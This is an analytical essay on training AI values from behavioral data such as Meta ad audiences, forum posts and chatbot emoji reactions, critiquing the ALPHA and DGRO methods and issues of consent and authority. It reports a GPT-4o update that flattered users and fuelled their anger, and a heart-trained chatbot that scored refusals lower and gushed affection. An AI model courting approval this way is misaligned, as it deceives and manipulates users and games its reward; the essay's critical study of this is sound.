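# Using Population Behavior Data to Set AI Values: Consent, Context and Authority

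## What it means to take an AI system's values from people's behavior

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its developer first trains it on a vast body of writing, after which it can continue almost any text, whether kind or cruel, true or false. In later rounds of training, developers address how it ought to answer questions such as whether to report a colleague or whether abortion should be legal. This work is usually called *alignment*, which means making an AI system act in line with chosen values or intentions.

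*Value sourcing* means choosing where the values or preferences trained into an AI system come from. One possible source is *behavioral data*, meaning records of what people did or were shown, such as views, clicks, purchases and votes on posts, rather than what they said they valued. Developers who use these records are often looking for *group values*, the values or opinions that someone attributes to a set of people, such as an age group, a region or an online community.

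### How values get into a model

Values enter mostly through *fine-tuning*, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset to change how it responds. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for ChatGPT. The company first trains the model on good answers written by people and other models. It then gives the model a prompt, scores the model's answer, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. It combines separate scores for whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The choice of scores and the weight given to each shape how the model behaves. Many of these scores come from a *reward model*, a second model that has learned to predict somebody's judgments, so the values depend in large part on whose judgments it learned.

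Written principles are the most visible source of an AI system's values. Anthropic says the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 is the final authority on how Claude should behave, and Claude uses the document to write and rank training examples. OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose changes, dozens of people have contributed text, and a cross-section of departments approves the result. Both companies seek outside comment, but their own staff write the documents.

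Paid raters compare a model's answers and pick the better one. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documents of five large developers and found that the early documents described these workers in detail. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used 40 contractors. About half worked in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States, three quarters were under 35, and 90% had a degree. Anthropic's early raters all lived in the United States.

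Surveys reach more people but are run less often. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes one in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four answers to each of a series of contested prompts. A model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' roughly 80% of the time. The differences clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes these differences suggested, deferred some and set others aside. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reports a further part of that study, in which participants also rated and wrote criteria for a good answer. A developer can read those criteria to see why people preferred one response, but scores built from them picked the answer a rater preferred only a little over 60% of the time.

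In public deliberation, people discuss principles with one another before they settle on any, whereas behavioral data can be collected without bringing people together or asking them anything.

| Value source | What the developer collects | Whose judgment enters | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written principles | Rules and the reasons for them | Company staff, with outside advice | Few authors, no mandate from the people affected |
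| Paid raters | Choices between answers | Contractors working to company guidelines | Small, unrepresentative pools |
| Surveys | Stated opinions or rankings | Recruited respondents | Cost, refusals, little time to reflect |
| Public deliberation | Proposals that follow discussion | Invited members of the public | Slow, and small in numbers |
| Behavioral data | Views, clicks, reactions, votes | Whoever acted, or whoever the platform reached | No stated reasons, and nobody asked |

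Developers mix these sources freely, although raters and survey respondents know that someone wants their judgment, unlike people scrolling past an ad.

### Why developers turn to behavior

The case for using behavior starts with the faults of the alternatives. In *ALPHA*, Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), who train models on the audiences of Meta ads, point to earlier findings that models pick up the outlook of their raters, who tend to be young, liberal, well educated and not religious. Citing other researchers, they add that opinion surveys are costly and that fewer people answer them than used to. Platforms, meanwhile, already log likes, comments and shares for advertising and market research. ALPHA turns about 1.5 million ads into some 50 million training examples, compared with 40 contractors or 1,000 survey respondents. Many of those examples reuse the same ads, so they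 don't represent 50 million separate opinions.

*Density-Guided Response Optimization* (Gerard and Volkova, 2026) presents DGRO, a method that learns from the posts an online community accepts. Gerard and Volkova built it for communities that are hard to survey, such as support groups for people with eating disorders. These groups often have no money or staff for labeling examples, and outside raters might misread what counts as a caring reply. If behavior is the only usable evidence of a group's norms, a model built without it may ignore those norms.

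A third argument comes from inside Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that expert raters poorly represent the people who actually use a chatbot, and they train on users' heart-emoji reactions instead. But only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart, and the hearts clustered in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, often as a way of saying goodbye. A developer who replaces raters with behavior data therefore still relies on a narrow sample, made up of the people who bother to react. Gerard and Volkova concede a similar limit for forums, where accepted posts reflect whoever is most able or willing to take part.

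### What the leading developers have disclosed

Meta and OpenAI have both said that they train on user reactions. Meta's researchers trained versions of a Llama model on heart reactions and tested them on live users, with at least a million prompts for each version. The most strongly trained version drew 28% more hearts. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Its first public statement on that update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), described such feedback as part of how OpenAI teaches models to apply its principles, which comes close to admitting that user behavior helps set their values.

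AI companies have previously trained systems on the behavior of people who were not talking to a chatbot. Chalkidis documents that Anthropic first trained its early reward models partly on Reddit and StackExchange material, treating upvotes as a sign of preference, and that Meta used similar data for Llama 2.

Google's disclosures don't make clear whether it takes values from people's chats. Its training-data summary for the Gemma 4 model lists chats with its Gemini apps among the user data it draws on, and its Gemini privacy notice (Google, 2026) extends the listed uses of people's data to its generative AI models. But a developer can train on chats to improve coding or grammar without taking any values from them.

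None of these examples shows a leading developer saying that it sets a model's values from ad views, purchases or the habits of a demographic group. ALPHA and DGRO are research projects, and it is unknown whether anyone does the same in a commercial model. Developers' silence is weak evidence that they don't, because they now disclose less. Chalkidis found that the documents for newer models contain far less about human feedback than those of 2022 and 2023, and that half the projects had no explicit statement of who chose the objectives.

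### Three uses of the same data

A developer can do three different things with an inferred value, and much of the disagreement about these projects comes from treating them as the same.

*Describing* means predicting a group's opinions. For example, a county health office might use a model to estimate how residents over 65 would answer a question about evening clinics before it pays for a survey. The survey would reveal a wrong prediction, but the office might skip it, or assume that an individual resident holds the group's average view. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, tested how much demographic details help to predict an individual's ratings. On most of their datasets the gain was small. The exception was a survey of political opinion, where party affiliation helped a great deal.

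*Adapting* means fitting a model to one community. Gerard and Volkova give the example of a question about weight loss, which calls for different replies on a medical advice forum and in a peer support group. An assistant that serves only the support group can reasonably learn to reply the way that group does. If the group's members have been told the assistant is there, they can see what it does, complain about it and ask the moderators to switch it off.

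*Setting defaults* means deciding how a model treats everyone. Suppose a man who has never changed his chatbot's settings asks whether to lend money to a brother who still owes him from last time. How much weight the answer gives to family duty and to caution is a default, which OpenAI describes as the assistant's best guess when the user has expressed no preference. He can override it by asking for a different slant, but he would first have to notice the existing one. If that slant came from ad audiences in a few American states, it also affects people elsewhere who never appeared in the data.

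The same table of ad audiences might be good enough for the health office's rough guess but unfit for deciding what the chatbot tells the brother. This difference matters in ALPHA, where Bhattacharyya and colleagues present their results as alignment with society's values, but several of their main tests measure how closely a model's answers match survey answers. A good score on those tests supports using the model to describe a population. Using it to set defaults requires a further argument for why a model should reflect those answers when it advises people.

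### The parties

Training a model on data about a Facebook ad involves six parties. The *people whose behavior it is* are the users who saw the ad, whether or not they cared about it. The *platform*, Meta, decided whom to show it to and later published a breakdown of the audience by age, gender and region. The *advertiser* wrote the message, paid for it and may have picked the target audience, so the data may also reflect its guesses about who would be interested. The *model builder* (for ALPHA, researchers at Adobe and several universities) turned that breakdown into training examples. The *model's users* get answers shaped by that training. The *groups described*, such as women in Texas, include people who have no Facebook account and whose behavior nobody recorded, yet the model's predictions about "Texan women" are claims about them too.

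One person can be in several of these positions at once, and their interests in each may conflict. A Texan woman might welcome a chatbot that understands her region and still object to anyone inferring her politics from ads. DGRO involves the community's moderators instead of the advertiser. They decide which posts stay up, which gives them a large influence on what the model learns.

### Why an accurate inference is not yet a legitimate one

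A model might predict without error that 70% of a region approves of corporal punishment in schools. Its builder would still have to decide how the model should answer a teacher there who asks for advice, a parent among the other 30%, or someone in another country. The prediction doesn't help with any of these decisions without a further premise, such as that the local majority should rule. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) makes this point about combining many people's values, which it argues is a problem of norms and collective choice that better optimization alone will not solve.

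People's behavior also may not reflect what they endorse. A forum member may stay silent because the moderators delete dissent. A model trained on the surviving posts would correctly predict what survives on that forum, but she would not have agreed to any of it. Gerard and Volkova say that acceptance, in their own method, describes how norms work in practice and should not be treated as endorsement or consent.

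Meta's developers had to decide for themselves how much a heart should count against a safe refusal, because more data on hearts could not have settled it. Their reward model predicted hearts extremely well, with a correlation of 0.95 between its scores and the actual change in hearts across ten versions of the chatbot. But it also gave proper refusals lower scores, and training heavily on it led the chatbot to sign off with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" Han and colleagues therefore kept separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, and gave hearts a weight of 0.1 in one version and 0.3 in another.

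OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter people, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. Users who tried it before launch had seemed to like it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and later called the launch the wrong decision, partly because its Model Spec discourages that behavior. The episode shows a developer declining to treat user approval as decisive. It doesn't isolate the effect of training on user reactions, because OpenAI blamed a combination of changes and said only that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had probably amplified the problem.

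A defender of behavioral data can reply that a few dozen employees writing a constitution have no mandate from the public either, and that using behavior at least gives people outside the company some influence over the values. I think this reply is right but incomplete.

A builder who takes an AI system's values from people's behavior still chooses which people and actions to include and how much weight to give them. Those choices are harder to see in 50 million examples made from ads than in a written document like the Model Spec, where anyone can quote a sentence and object to it. Any source of values needs *authorization*, meaning that someone entitled to make the decision has allowed that source for a given purpose.

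### What a reviewer asks, and in what order

The order of the questions matters because failing an early one can make the later ones irrelevant. For example, if ad audiences mostly reflect whom advertisers targeted, they are not evidence of what people value, even if those people consented to the use of their data. Before starting, the reviewer writes down which of the three uses the builder intends, since the answers may differ for each.

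1. How exactly does the record become model behavior, and who makes a choice along the way?
2. Does the behavior show what the group values, or something else, such as what a platform chose to display?
3. Does the new use fit the norms of the setting in which people shared the data?
4. What consent does the use need, and did anyone give it?
5. What does the law allow?
6. What could the inferences do to the people they describe, including those who are not in the data?
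7. Who is entitled to approve this use, and have they done so?

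## Tracing how ad and forum data become model behavior

Meta and Reddit recorded people's behavior for purposes other than teaching a chatbot values. Turning those records into training examples for ALPHA and DGRO required decisions about what to count, what to correct for and what to treat as the right answer. These decisions determine whose preferences the model learns, or whether it learns preferences at all, even though most of them look like routine data cleaning.

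### From an ad to a set of percentages

ALPHA's source is Meta's Ad Library, a public archive of ads from Facebook, Instagram and the company's other services. *Align Via Actions*, an earlier preprint of the work by Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues, calls the dataset AVA50M and includes sample prompts and task counts that help to reconstruct the method. The researchers collected 1,494,781 ads and removed those that were duplicates or lacked text, a date or a location, leaving 1,474,367 ads from 122,636 advertisers. Because their models read only text, they replaced images and videos with written descriptions.

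For each ad, the archive lists the share of the audience in each state and in each combination of age range and gender. Facebook's *Archived Ad*, the technical reference for these records, defines both as shares of the accounts that the ad reached. An entry might show that 16% of those accounts were in California, but it doesn't identify the accounts or show whether anyone clicked. The archive also gives a range for the ad's total *impressions*, which count each time the ad was shown to a person, even if that person scrolled past without reading it.

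Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe this signal as stronger in the 2026 paper than in the preprint. In the preprint, they look for the group that "viewed" an ad more than others. In the matching passage of the 2026 paper, they look for the group that "engaged with" it more, and elsewhere they list likes, shares and comments among their signals. The fields that Facebook defines for archived ads include none of these three.

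The archive also limits the subject matter, because for ads shown in the United States it gives the audience breakdown only if Meta has classed the ad as political or about a social issue. Many of the sample ads fit that description, including ads from Goldman Sachs on investing in Black women, the charity Polaris on human trafficking, and DoorDash on a food bank. Another is an ordinary lease offer for a Nissan Sentra, so the classification is imprecise. ALPHA therefore mostly records who saw companies' and campaigners' messages on public issues, along with some ordinary product advertising.

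Meta lets advertisers choose an audience by location, age, education, interests, past purchases, lists of existing customers and "lookalike" audiences who resemble them (Meta, 2021). It keeps the choices made for political and issue ads in a separate dataset, open only to approved researchers. Someone with only the public record can see that 16% of an audience was Californian, but not whether the advertiser targeted Californians.

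### Correcting for the size of each group

Large states receive more of almost every ad, simply because more people live there. Bhattacharyya and colleagues correct for this by dividing each group's share of the audience by its share of the population:

index = group's share of the ad's audience ÷ group's share of the population

An index of 1 means the ad reached the group in proportion to its size. In their example of an ad for the design program Adobe Illustrator, California had the largest share of the audience, 16%. The U.S. Census Bureau (2021) counted 331,449,281 residents in the 2020 census. Its state figures list 39,538,223 in California, or 11.9%, and 3,271,616 in Utah, or just under 1%. California's index is 16 ÷ 11.9, or 1.34. Suppose Utah had 1.5% of the audience (an invented figure, although Utah does move up in the researchers' corrected chart). Its index would be about 1.5,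 so it would rank above California with less than a tenth of California's audience.

The researchers conclude that the corrected figures show which groups are "genuinely more interested". But they name three causes of uneven delivery (population size, audience interest and advertiser targeting), and dividing by population removes only the first. If Adobe had paid to reach design students in Utah, the state's index would rise just as it would if Utahns were more interested. The index would also rise on every ad if Utahns were more likely than other Americans to use Facebook, because the census counts people with no account.

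Small ads make a state's index noisy. One of the sample ads, a BuzzFeed piece about supporting small businesses, cost less than $100. If an ad like that reached 800 accounts, Utah's proportional share would be eight accounts, and four more would raise its index to 1.5.

For the state comparisons, the researchers then turn the index into a ranking. An ad that reached every state almost equally still has a top three, and the model learns those three states as the answer, just as it would if the differences were large.

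### Four training tasks

Bhattacharyya and colleagues turn the ranked ads into four kinds of exercise, two of which they call *transcreation* (adapting an ad to another group) and *transsuasion* (making it more persuasive). The counts below come from the preprint and total 58.5 million.

| Task | What the model receives | The answer it learns to give | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an ad for a group | Advertiser, dates, budget, keywords, target group | The real ad | 4.1 million |
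| Predicting the audience | The ad and its details | Most often the ad's budget, otherwise its impressions or the group it reached best | 5.0 million |
| Adapting an ad to another group | An ad that did well with one group | A similar ad by the same advertiser that did well with another | 20.2 million |
| Making an ad more persuasive | An ad with fewer views or a smaller budget | A similar ad with more | 29.2 million |

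In one writing exercise, the prompt gives the advertiser (Goldman Sachs), the campaign date (March 2021), the budget ($600 to $699), five keywords and the ad's top three states (Maryland, Louisiana and Alabama). The model has to produce the company's actual text about investing in Black women. In a prediction exercise, the model reads a BuzzFeed ad about public transportation and has to name the ad's top three states (Massachusetts, New York and Vermont).

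Only about 1.25 million examples, or 2%, are direct questions about which gender, age group or state an ad reached best. Far more of the training consists of rewriting one ad as another. For this, the researchers paired ads from the same advertiser that had similar meanings but different wording, and put the one with the better result second. A state counted as a new target only if its rank differed by at least three places between the two ads.

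One DoorDash pair shows what a model can learn from such an exercise. The prompt tells the model that an ad does poorly with people aged 25 to 34 and asks for a version that better suits their "preferences and cultural nuances". The first ad promises a donated meal in Miami for each order from a restaurant called Sushi Maki. The correct answer is almost the same ad, with a different restaurant, San Francisco instead of Miami, and a local food bank. DoorDash ran local versions of one campaign, and the San Francisco version reached relatively more people of that age. Nothing in the pair concerns young adults' outlook, and the word "preferences" comes from the researchers' prompt rather than from anything the audience did.

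In another group of exercises, the ad with the larger budget counts as the better one. Bhattacharyya and colleagues treat a larger budget as a sign of the marketer's confidence, which is reasonable, but it means the model is learning a marketer's judgment. About 6.8 million examples, or 12%, use budget as the training target.

Two of the sample exercises also use the same pair of ads: a Nissan ad that offers to double donations to national parks, and a shorter version of it. The shorter ad is the correct answer in both, in one because it drew more views and in the other because it suits people aged 55 to 64 better than people aged 35 to 44.

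### What the training changed

Bhattacharyya and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of Llama 2 and one of Llama 3, open models from Meta that are several generations old by late 2026. Each model went through the training examples once, with a slight adjustment after each batch to make the correct answers more probable. The researchers also mixed in ShareGPT, a set of chatbot conversations, to preserve the models' ability to chat, and CBC, another set of behavioral data. Any change in the finished models could come partly from these additions.

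The models learned some of the exercises better than others. On the preprint's test ads, the 13-billion-parameter model (parameters are a model's adjustable numbers) improved from 45% to 63% at naming the gender an ad reached best (guessing would give 50%). All three Llama 2 models got worse at naming the state an ad reached best. The smallest fell from 11.0% to 5.9% and the largest from 10.5% to 5.9% (guessing would give 2%). In the 2026 paper, the researchers report that their models outperform strong baselines on the training tasks, but an ordinary chat model does better at naming the state.

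Their main claim, though, is about opinions. They tested the models on OpinionQA-XL, a set of 14,554 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. None of the four ad exercises consists of answering such questions, so any gain on them would have to carry over from the ads.

*Representativeness* is a score for how closely a model's spread of answers matches a population's survey answers. Take a question about the country's future with four options from "very optimistic" to "very pessimistic", and suppose the public splits 10%, 40%, 35% and 15%. The score depends on how much of the model's spread someone would have to move, and how many steps along the scale, to reproduce the public's. For a question with N options,

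score = 1 − (distance between the two spreads ÷ (N − 1))

and the result is the average over all questions, here multiplied by 100. A model that puts 25% on each option would need 15 points moved one step at the optimistic end and 10 points moved one step at the other. That is a distance of 0.25, and a score of 92. A model that always picks "somewhat optimistic" would score 75. So a model can score above 90 on such a question with no knowledge of the public at all, just by spreading its answers evenly.

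*Steerability* measures how closely a model matches a group's survey answers when told to answer as a member of that group, such as a college graduate. The calculation is the same, except that the researchers try several phrasings of the instruction and keep the best score for each question.

| Model | Representativeness before | After | Steerability before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 83.61 | 85.15 | 79.09 | 81.95 |
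| Llama 2, 13 billion | 81.18 | 85.76 | 81.11 | 83.54 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 85.08 | 86.65 | 82.40 | 83.23 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 83.93 | 85.16 | not given | not given |

Results improve in all seven comparisons, which would be surprising if the training did nothing. But most of the gains are small, and the table has no margins of error. On surveys from March to August 2023, which the original Llama 2 models could not have seen, the largest model gained only 0.24 points.

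Scores rose more on some of the other tests. On the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, the largest model's representativeness rose from 89.90 to 93.88. On a test of cultural norms with Indian annotators, it rose from 68.90 to 73.67, although the ads had targeted Americans. Bhattacharyya and colleagues attribute this gain to the mixed makeup of American online audiences. The training could equally have improved something more general than knowledge of particular groups.

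Two of their own experiments point toward the second explanation. In one, they trained the 13-billion-parameter model on only 50,000 examples of a single task. When the task was making ads more persuasive, the model's representativeness rose to 84.82. That increase was about four fifths of the gain from training on the whole dataset, and it took less than a thousandth of the examples. In the other experiment, they left out one region of the country at a time while holding the number of examples constant. Without the West, average representativeness fell from 85.3 to 80.7. The model's match with local opinion fell by about the same amount in all four regions, and slightly more in the South. If the model had lost information about Westerners in particular, its match with Western opinion should have fallen most.

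A model may also contain more information about public opinion than its answers show. In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang found that estimates read from models' internal states matched human answers 52 to 66% better than the models' output did, an improvement competitive with fine-tuning. Training on ads might therefore bring out information already in Llama, or it might just make Llama spread its answers more evenly. A builder could test this by training the same model on the same ads with the audience labels shuffled. If the scores rose just as much, the real audience labels would have contributed nothing to the gain. ALPHA's main table compares it with ordinary chat models and models trained on other material, and those comparisons can't settle the question.

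A reviewer should also work from the tables, because the text of the 2026 paper doesn't always match them. Bhattacharyya and colleagues state a gain of 2.25 points on OpinionQA-XL for the smallest model, but the two scores beside it, 85.15 and 83.61, differ by 1.54. The 2.25-point gain is from the older, shorter OpinionQA test. For the 13-billion-parameter model on a test of global opinion, they write 85.61 in the text and 87.31 in the table. They also write that three of the four models improve on all benchmarks, but the largest model's score fell from 92.76 to 92.65 on a test built from TikTok descriptions of culture. The rule for pairing ads also differs between versions. The preprint required their wording to differ by more than 15 words, while the paper required more than 15 characters. None of these errors reverses the overall result.

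### From forum posts to a ranking of replies

DGRO is Gerard and Volkova's method for learning from a community's accepted posts. It requires an *embedding*, which represents each text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists, but it doesn't require group labels.

Suppose someone in a support forum writes that she is about to binge. The software embeds her post and finds the most similar earlier posts, 150 of them in the main tests. It then collects the replies that the community accepted in those conversations. To score a candidate reply, it measures how crowded the surrounding area is with accepted replies:

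density(x | h) = (1/k) × Σ K(x, xⱼ)

Here h is her post, x is the candidate reply, and the sum runs over the k accepted replies xⱼ from similar conversations. K is a measure of closeness that equals 1 when two replies have the same embedding and falls toward 0 as they move apart:

K(x, xⱼ) = exp(−distance² ÷ 2σ²)

The number σ sets how quickly a candidate's density falls as its distance from the accepted replies grows. With σ at 1, a candidate at a distance of 0.5 from every accepted reply has a density of 0.88, while one at a distance of 2 has a density of 0.14. Gerard and Volkova take the logarithm of the density, which leaves the order of the candidates unchanged.

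The software then pairs a higher-scoring candidate with a lower-scoring one and marks the first as preferred. These pairs go into *direct preference optimization*, a standard training method that makes a model more likely to produce the preferred text in each pair. People normally supply the preferences, but DGRO takes them from the density ranking, so a reply counts as better because it resembles what the community has accepted in similar conversations.

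Gerard and Volkova tested whether density tracks preference by comparing it with readers' votes on Reddit replies. Across seven communities, density correctly identified the more popular reply 57 to 72% of the time, compared with 65 to 80% for a reward model trained on human preferences and 50% for guessing. Density was nearly as accurate as the reward model on r/askhistorians (72% versus 74%) but much less accurate on r/asksocialscience (64% versus 80%). Accuracy was higher where voters agreed more strongly.

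In this test, unlike in the method itself, Gerard and Volkova estimated density from a pool that included less popular replies as well as popular ones. The result therefore shows that a typical reply is somewhat more likely to be the one readers prefer, but it doesn't directly show whether a record of accepted posts separates good replies from bad.

The researchers then applied DGRO to four communities without preference labels. Three were eating-disorder support communities on Reddit (about 9.2 million posts), specialist forums (1.6 million) and Twitter (43,000). The fourth was a set of conflict-documentation groups on VK, a Russian-language social network, with about 8.3 million posts. The researchers treated upvotes and long discussions as signs of acceptance on Reddit, replies and retweets on Twitter, and likes and reposts on VK. Replies are an ambiguous sign because people also reply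 to object.

Three AI models chose which of two replies was more relevant and more authentic to the community. The percentages show how often they preferred replies from Pythia-2.8B, a small model, when it was trained with DGRO rather than left unchanged, given examples of community posts in its prompt, or fine-tuned on community posts in the ordinary way.

| Community | Against the unadapted model | Against examples in the prompt | Against ordinary fine-tuning |
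|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders, Reddit | 75.4% | 65.8% | 53.8% |
| Eating disorders, forums | 72.2% | 64.1% | 57.6% |
| Eating disorders, Twitter | 76.1% | 66.3% | 56.9% |
| Conflict groups, VK | 80.7% | 59.9% | 55.3% |

The last column isolates the effect of the density ranking, because it compares the method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same posts. The advantage there is modest, and it is smallest on Reddit, where Gerard and Volkova report 58.8% in their text but 53.8% in their table.

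The AI judges are fairly reliable for this purpose. Three human experts per community reviewed 200 examples in all, and the judges matched the experts' majority about 78% of the time, though the experts agreed only moderately among themselves. But neither the judges nor the experts had to assess whether a reply was safe, and in a community about eating disorders, a reply can sound authentic and still encourage someone to eat less.

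Ranking candidates by density also fails when all of them are poor. Gerard and Volkova describe a conversation in an eating-disorder community about whether pharmacies can safely mix their own semaglutide, a weight-loss drug. The real reply warned that nobody could guarantee the safety of those products. The training software compared two machine-written candidates, a confused question from a supposed pharmacist and a sentence recommending the keto diet for better health. It ranked the diet advice higher and marked it as preferred in the training pair. A reviewer would find such an error only by reading a sample of the pairs.

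### What to ask for on paper

A builder should be able to explain the whole process in a few pages that someone outside the project can follow. Vague descriptions are common, so a reviewer should know which ones to send back.

| Item | What the builder should write down | Answer to send back |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The archive, the dates, what it leaves out, and who could influence the records | "Public social media data" |
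| Unit of observation | What a single record counts | "Engagement" |
| Transformations | Every calculation and filter, with one record worked through from start to finish | "Normalized for population" |
| Training task | Real prompts and answers, the number of each kind, and any other data in the mix | "Behavioral fine-tuning" |
| Intended use | Describing, adapting or setting defaults, and for which people | "Alignment with society" |

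The worked record is the most useful of these. Anyone who reads the DoorDash pair can see that the right answer for people aged 25 to 34 is a different restaurant in a different city. A reviewer should also pick several records at random, because the builder will naturally choose a clear one.

The builder should use the platform's own definition of the unit of observation throughout. If Meta counts accounts reached, the builder shouldn't call the result a preference in the training prompt without separate evidence that it is one. The builder should also state who is included in the count. The preprint's comparison of age groups includes boys and girls aged 13 to 17, but this detail is missing from the 2026 paper's main text.

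The intended use needs to be stated just as precisely. Gerard and Volkova call DGRO unsuitable for general-purpose or platform-wide alignment, and treat it as a tool for analysis unless a community consents and has ways to govern it and seek redress. Their position rules out using DGRO to set a model's defaults, and allows using it to adapt a model to a community only under those conditions.

ALPHA's terms are less clear. In the preprint, Bhattacharyya and colleagues promised to release the data on request, record every request and forbid political campaigning and lobbying. On the project's website, they write that the dataset can align any language model with societal opinions and can also teach it to write ads and select audiences. They offer their annotations there under the MIT License, a standard software license that doesn't restrict what the material is used for, and leave the ads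 under Meta's terms. A campaign consultant could read the website and conclude that he may train a model to write political ads for women in Texas, which the promised policy would forbid. Before approving a project that uses this data, a reviewer should get the current terms in writing, along with the name of whoever will enforce them.

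## Testing whether the behavior shows what a group values

A builder can document every step from an ad to a training example and still be wrong about what the ad's audience values. For example, Utah's rise in the corrected ranking for the Illustrator ad could reflect Adobe's targeting as easily as Utahns' interest.

### The case for trusting behavior

In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed that an economist could work out a shopper's preferences from her purchases alone, an approach now called *revealed preference theory*. If she buys tea when coffee costs the same, she has revealed that she prefers tea. If she buys coffee the next day at the same prices, either her tastes have changed or her choices don't come from a stable preference. Later economists proved that when a person's choices pass a strict version of this consistency test, a single ranking of the options can account for all of them.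 The approach appeals to economists who trust what people do over what they say, because a purchase costs the buyer money, while survey respondents can easily misreport their behavior, as they do when they overstate how often they vote.

Psychologists have measured the link between attitudes and behavior by recording people's attitudes and then watching what they do. Kraus's *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* pooled 88 such studies in 1995 and found an average correlation of 0.38, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Suppose half of a town supports a recycling scheme and half of the town joins it. At that correlation, 69% of the supporters would join, and so would 31% of everyone else. The link was stronger when people were certain of their attitude or had direct experience of what it concerned.

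*Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (Wallace, Paulson and colleagues, 2005), a larger analysis of 797 studies, found an average correlation of 0.41 between attitudes and behavior. The correlation fell to 0.30 when the behavior was harder than usual and people felt more social pressure than usual to perform it.

Even if a click reflects a person's views only slightly, other influences on clicking, such as boredom or a funny photo, should roughly cancel out over 100,000 people, and the regions that care most about a subject should still click most. This is the best argument for ALPHA's approach, but it depends on those influences being similar in every group. If advertisers aim more climate ads at Oregon than at Alabama, adding more people to the data won't remove the difference.

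Bhattacharyya and colleagues base their project on the psychological research and state its principle in terms of individuals, saying that someone who often engages with environmental content probably holds pro-environmental views. They also cite a 1974 article on voting by Stanley Kelley and Thad Mirer as evidence that party ties and past votes predict political attitudes. But Kelley and Mirer mainly did the reverse, predicting votes from what people told interviewers they liked and disliked about the parties and candidates. Their success therefore supports asking people directly.

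### What ALPHA's correlations measure

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also tested the idea on their own data. They wanted to know whether groups that resemble each other in the ads that reach them also resemble each other in their survey answers. In the preprint, Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe the calculation:

1. For each pair of states, they compare the states' rankings across all the ads. Two states are similar if the same ads do relatively well in both.
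2. For each pair, they compare the spread of answers to Pew survey questions, using the same kind of distance as in the representativeness score.
3. They correlate the two sets of similarity scores across all the pairs.

The correlation in the 2026 paper is 0.87 for regions and 0.65 for groups defined by age and gender. Both are high even though Pew chose its respondents without regard to Meta's ads, so the ad records probably contain some information about public opinion.

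The figures are much weaker evidence of what any group believes. Suppose the South and the Midwest give similar answers about gun control, while the West differs from both. If every answer in every region were reversed, so that supporters became opponents, the regions would resemble one another as much as before, and the correlation would still be 0.87. A high correlation between similarities therefore can't show that anyone could infer support for gun control from an ad's audience.

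Demographics alone could also explain why regions with similar ads hold similar opinions. Two regions with a similar mix of ages, races, incomes and urban residents will tend to hold similar opinions, and advertisers will tend to target them in similar ways. A builder can check this by using census data to measure how alike each pair of regions is, then testing whether similarity in ads predicts similarity in opinion any better than demographic similarity does.

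It is also unclear how many pairs the correlation is based on. Fifty states make 1,225 pairs, but the preprint's chart of opinions covers only four regions, which make six. With six pairs, a correlation of 0.87 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.20 to 0.99, and even that is too narrow because each region appears in three of the pairs. The preprint also gives the regional figure as 0.83 rather than 0.87.

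The printed formula for the first step can't be the one that produced the results. It takes each state's rank within an ad, which is at most about 50, and divides by roughly the cube of the number of ads. With nearly 1.5 million ads, the formula would give almost exactly 1 for every pair of states, but the published chart's scale runs from about −0.4 to 1. The researchers probably ranked the ads within each state, which is the usual method, and described it wrongly. A reviewer should ask for the code and the list of pairs, and ask how the researchers matched Meta's age bands, which start at 13, to Pew's surveys of adults.

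### How an ad finds its audience

ALPHA's data show whom an ad reached, not who liked or shared it. Even the training task that Bhattacharyya and colleagues label "engagement" compares ads by impressions. Revealed preference theory doesn't apply here because the people in an ad's audience made no choice, unlike the shopper who picked tea from a shelf. The advertiser decided who was eligible to see the ad, and Meta's software selected which of those people saw it.

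The software decides by auction. Each time a space opens on someone's screen, the ads eligible for that person compete, and Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. In an invented example, an ad has a bid of 10 and a quality score of 0.05. If Meta predicts that a woman will click 2% of the time and a man 1%, the ad's total value is 0.25 for her and 0.15 for him. Against a rival ad worth 0.20 for both, it is shown only to the woman. Repeated over thousands of auctions, this gives the ad a mostly female audience before any man has had a chance to respond to it.

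Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, measured the effect by spending over $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads. They gave the ads they compared the same target audience, so any difference in who saw them had to arise after targeting. An ad's content strongly affected who saw it. Ads about bodybuilding could reach an audience that was more than 80% male, and ads about cosmetics could reach one that was more than 90% female.

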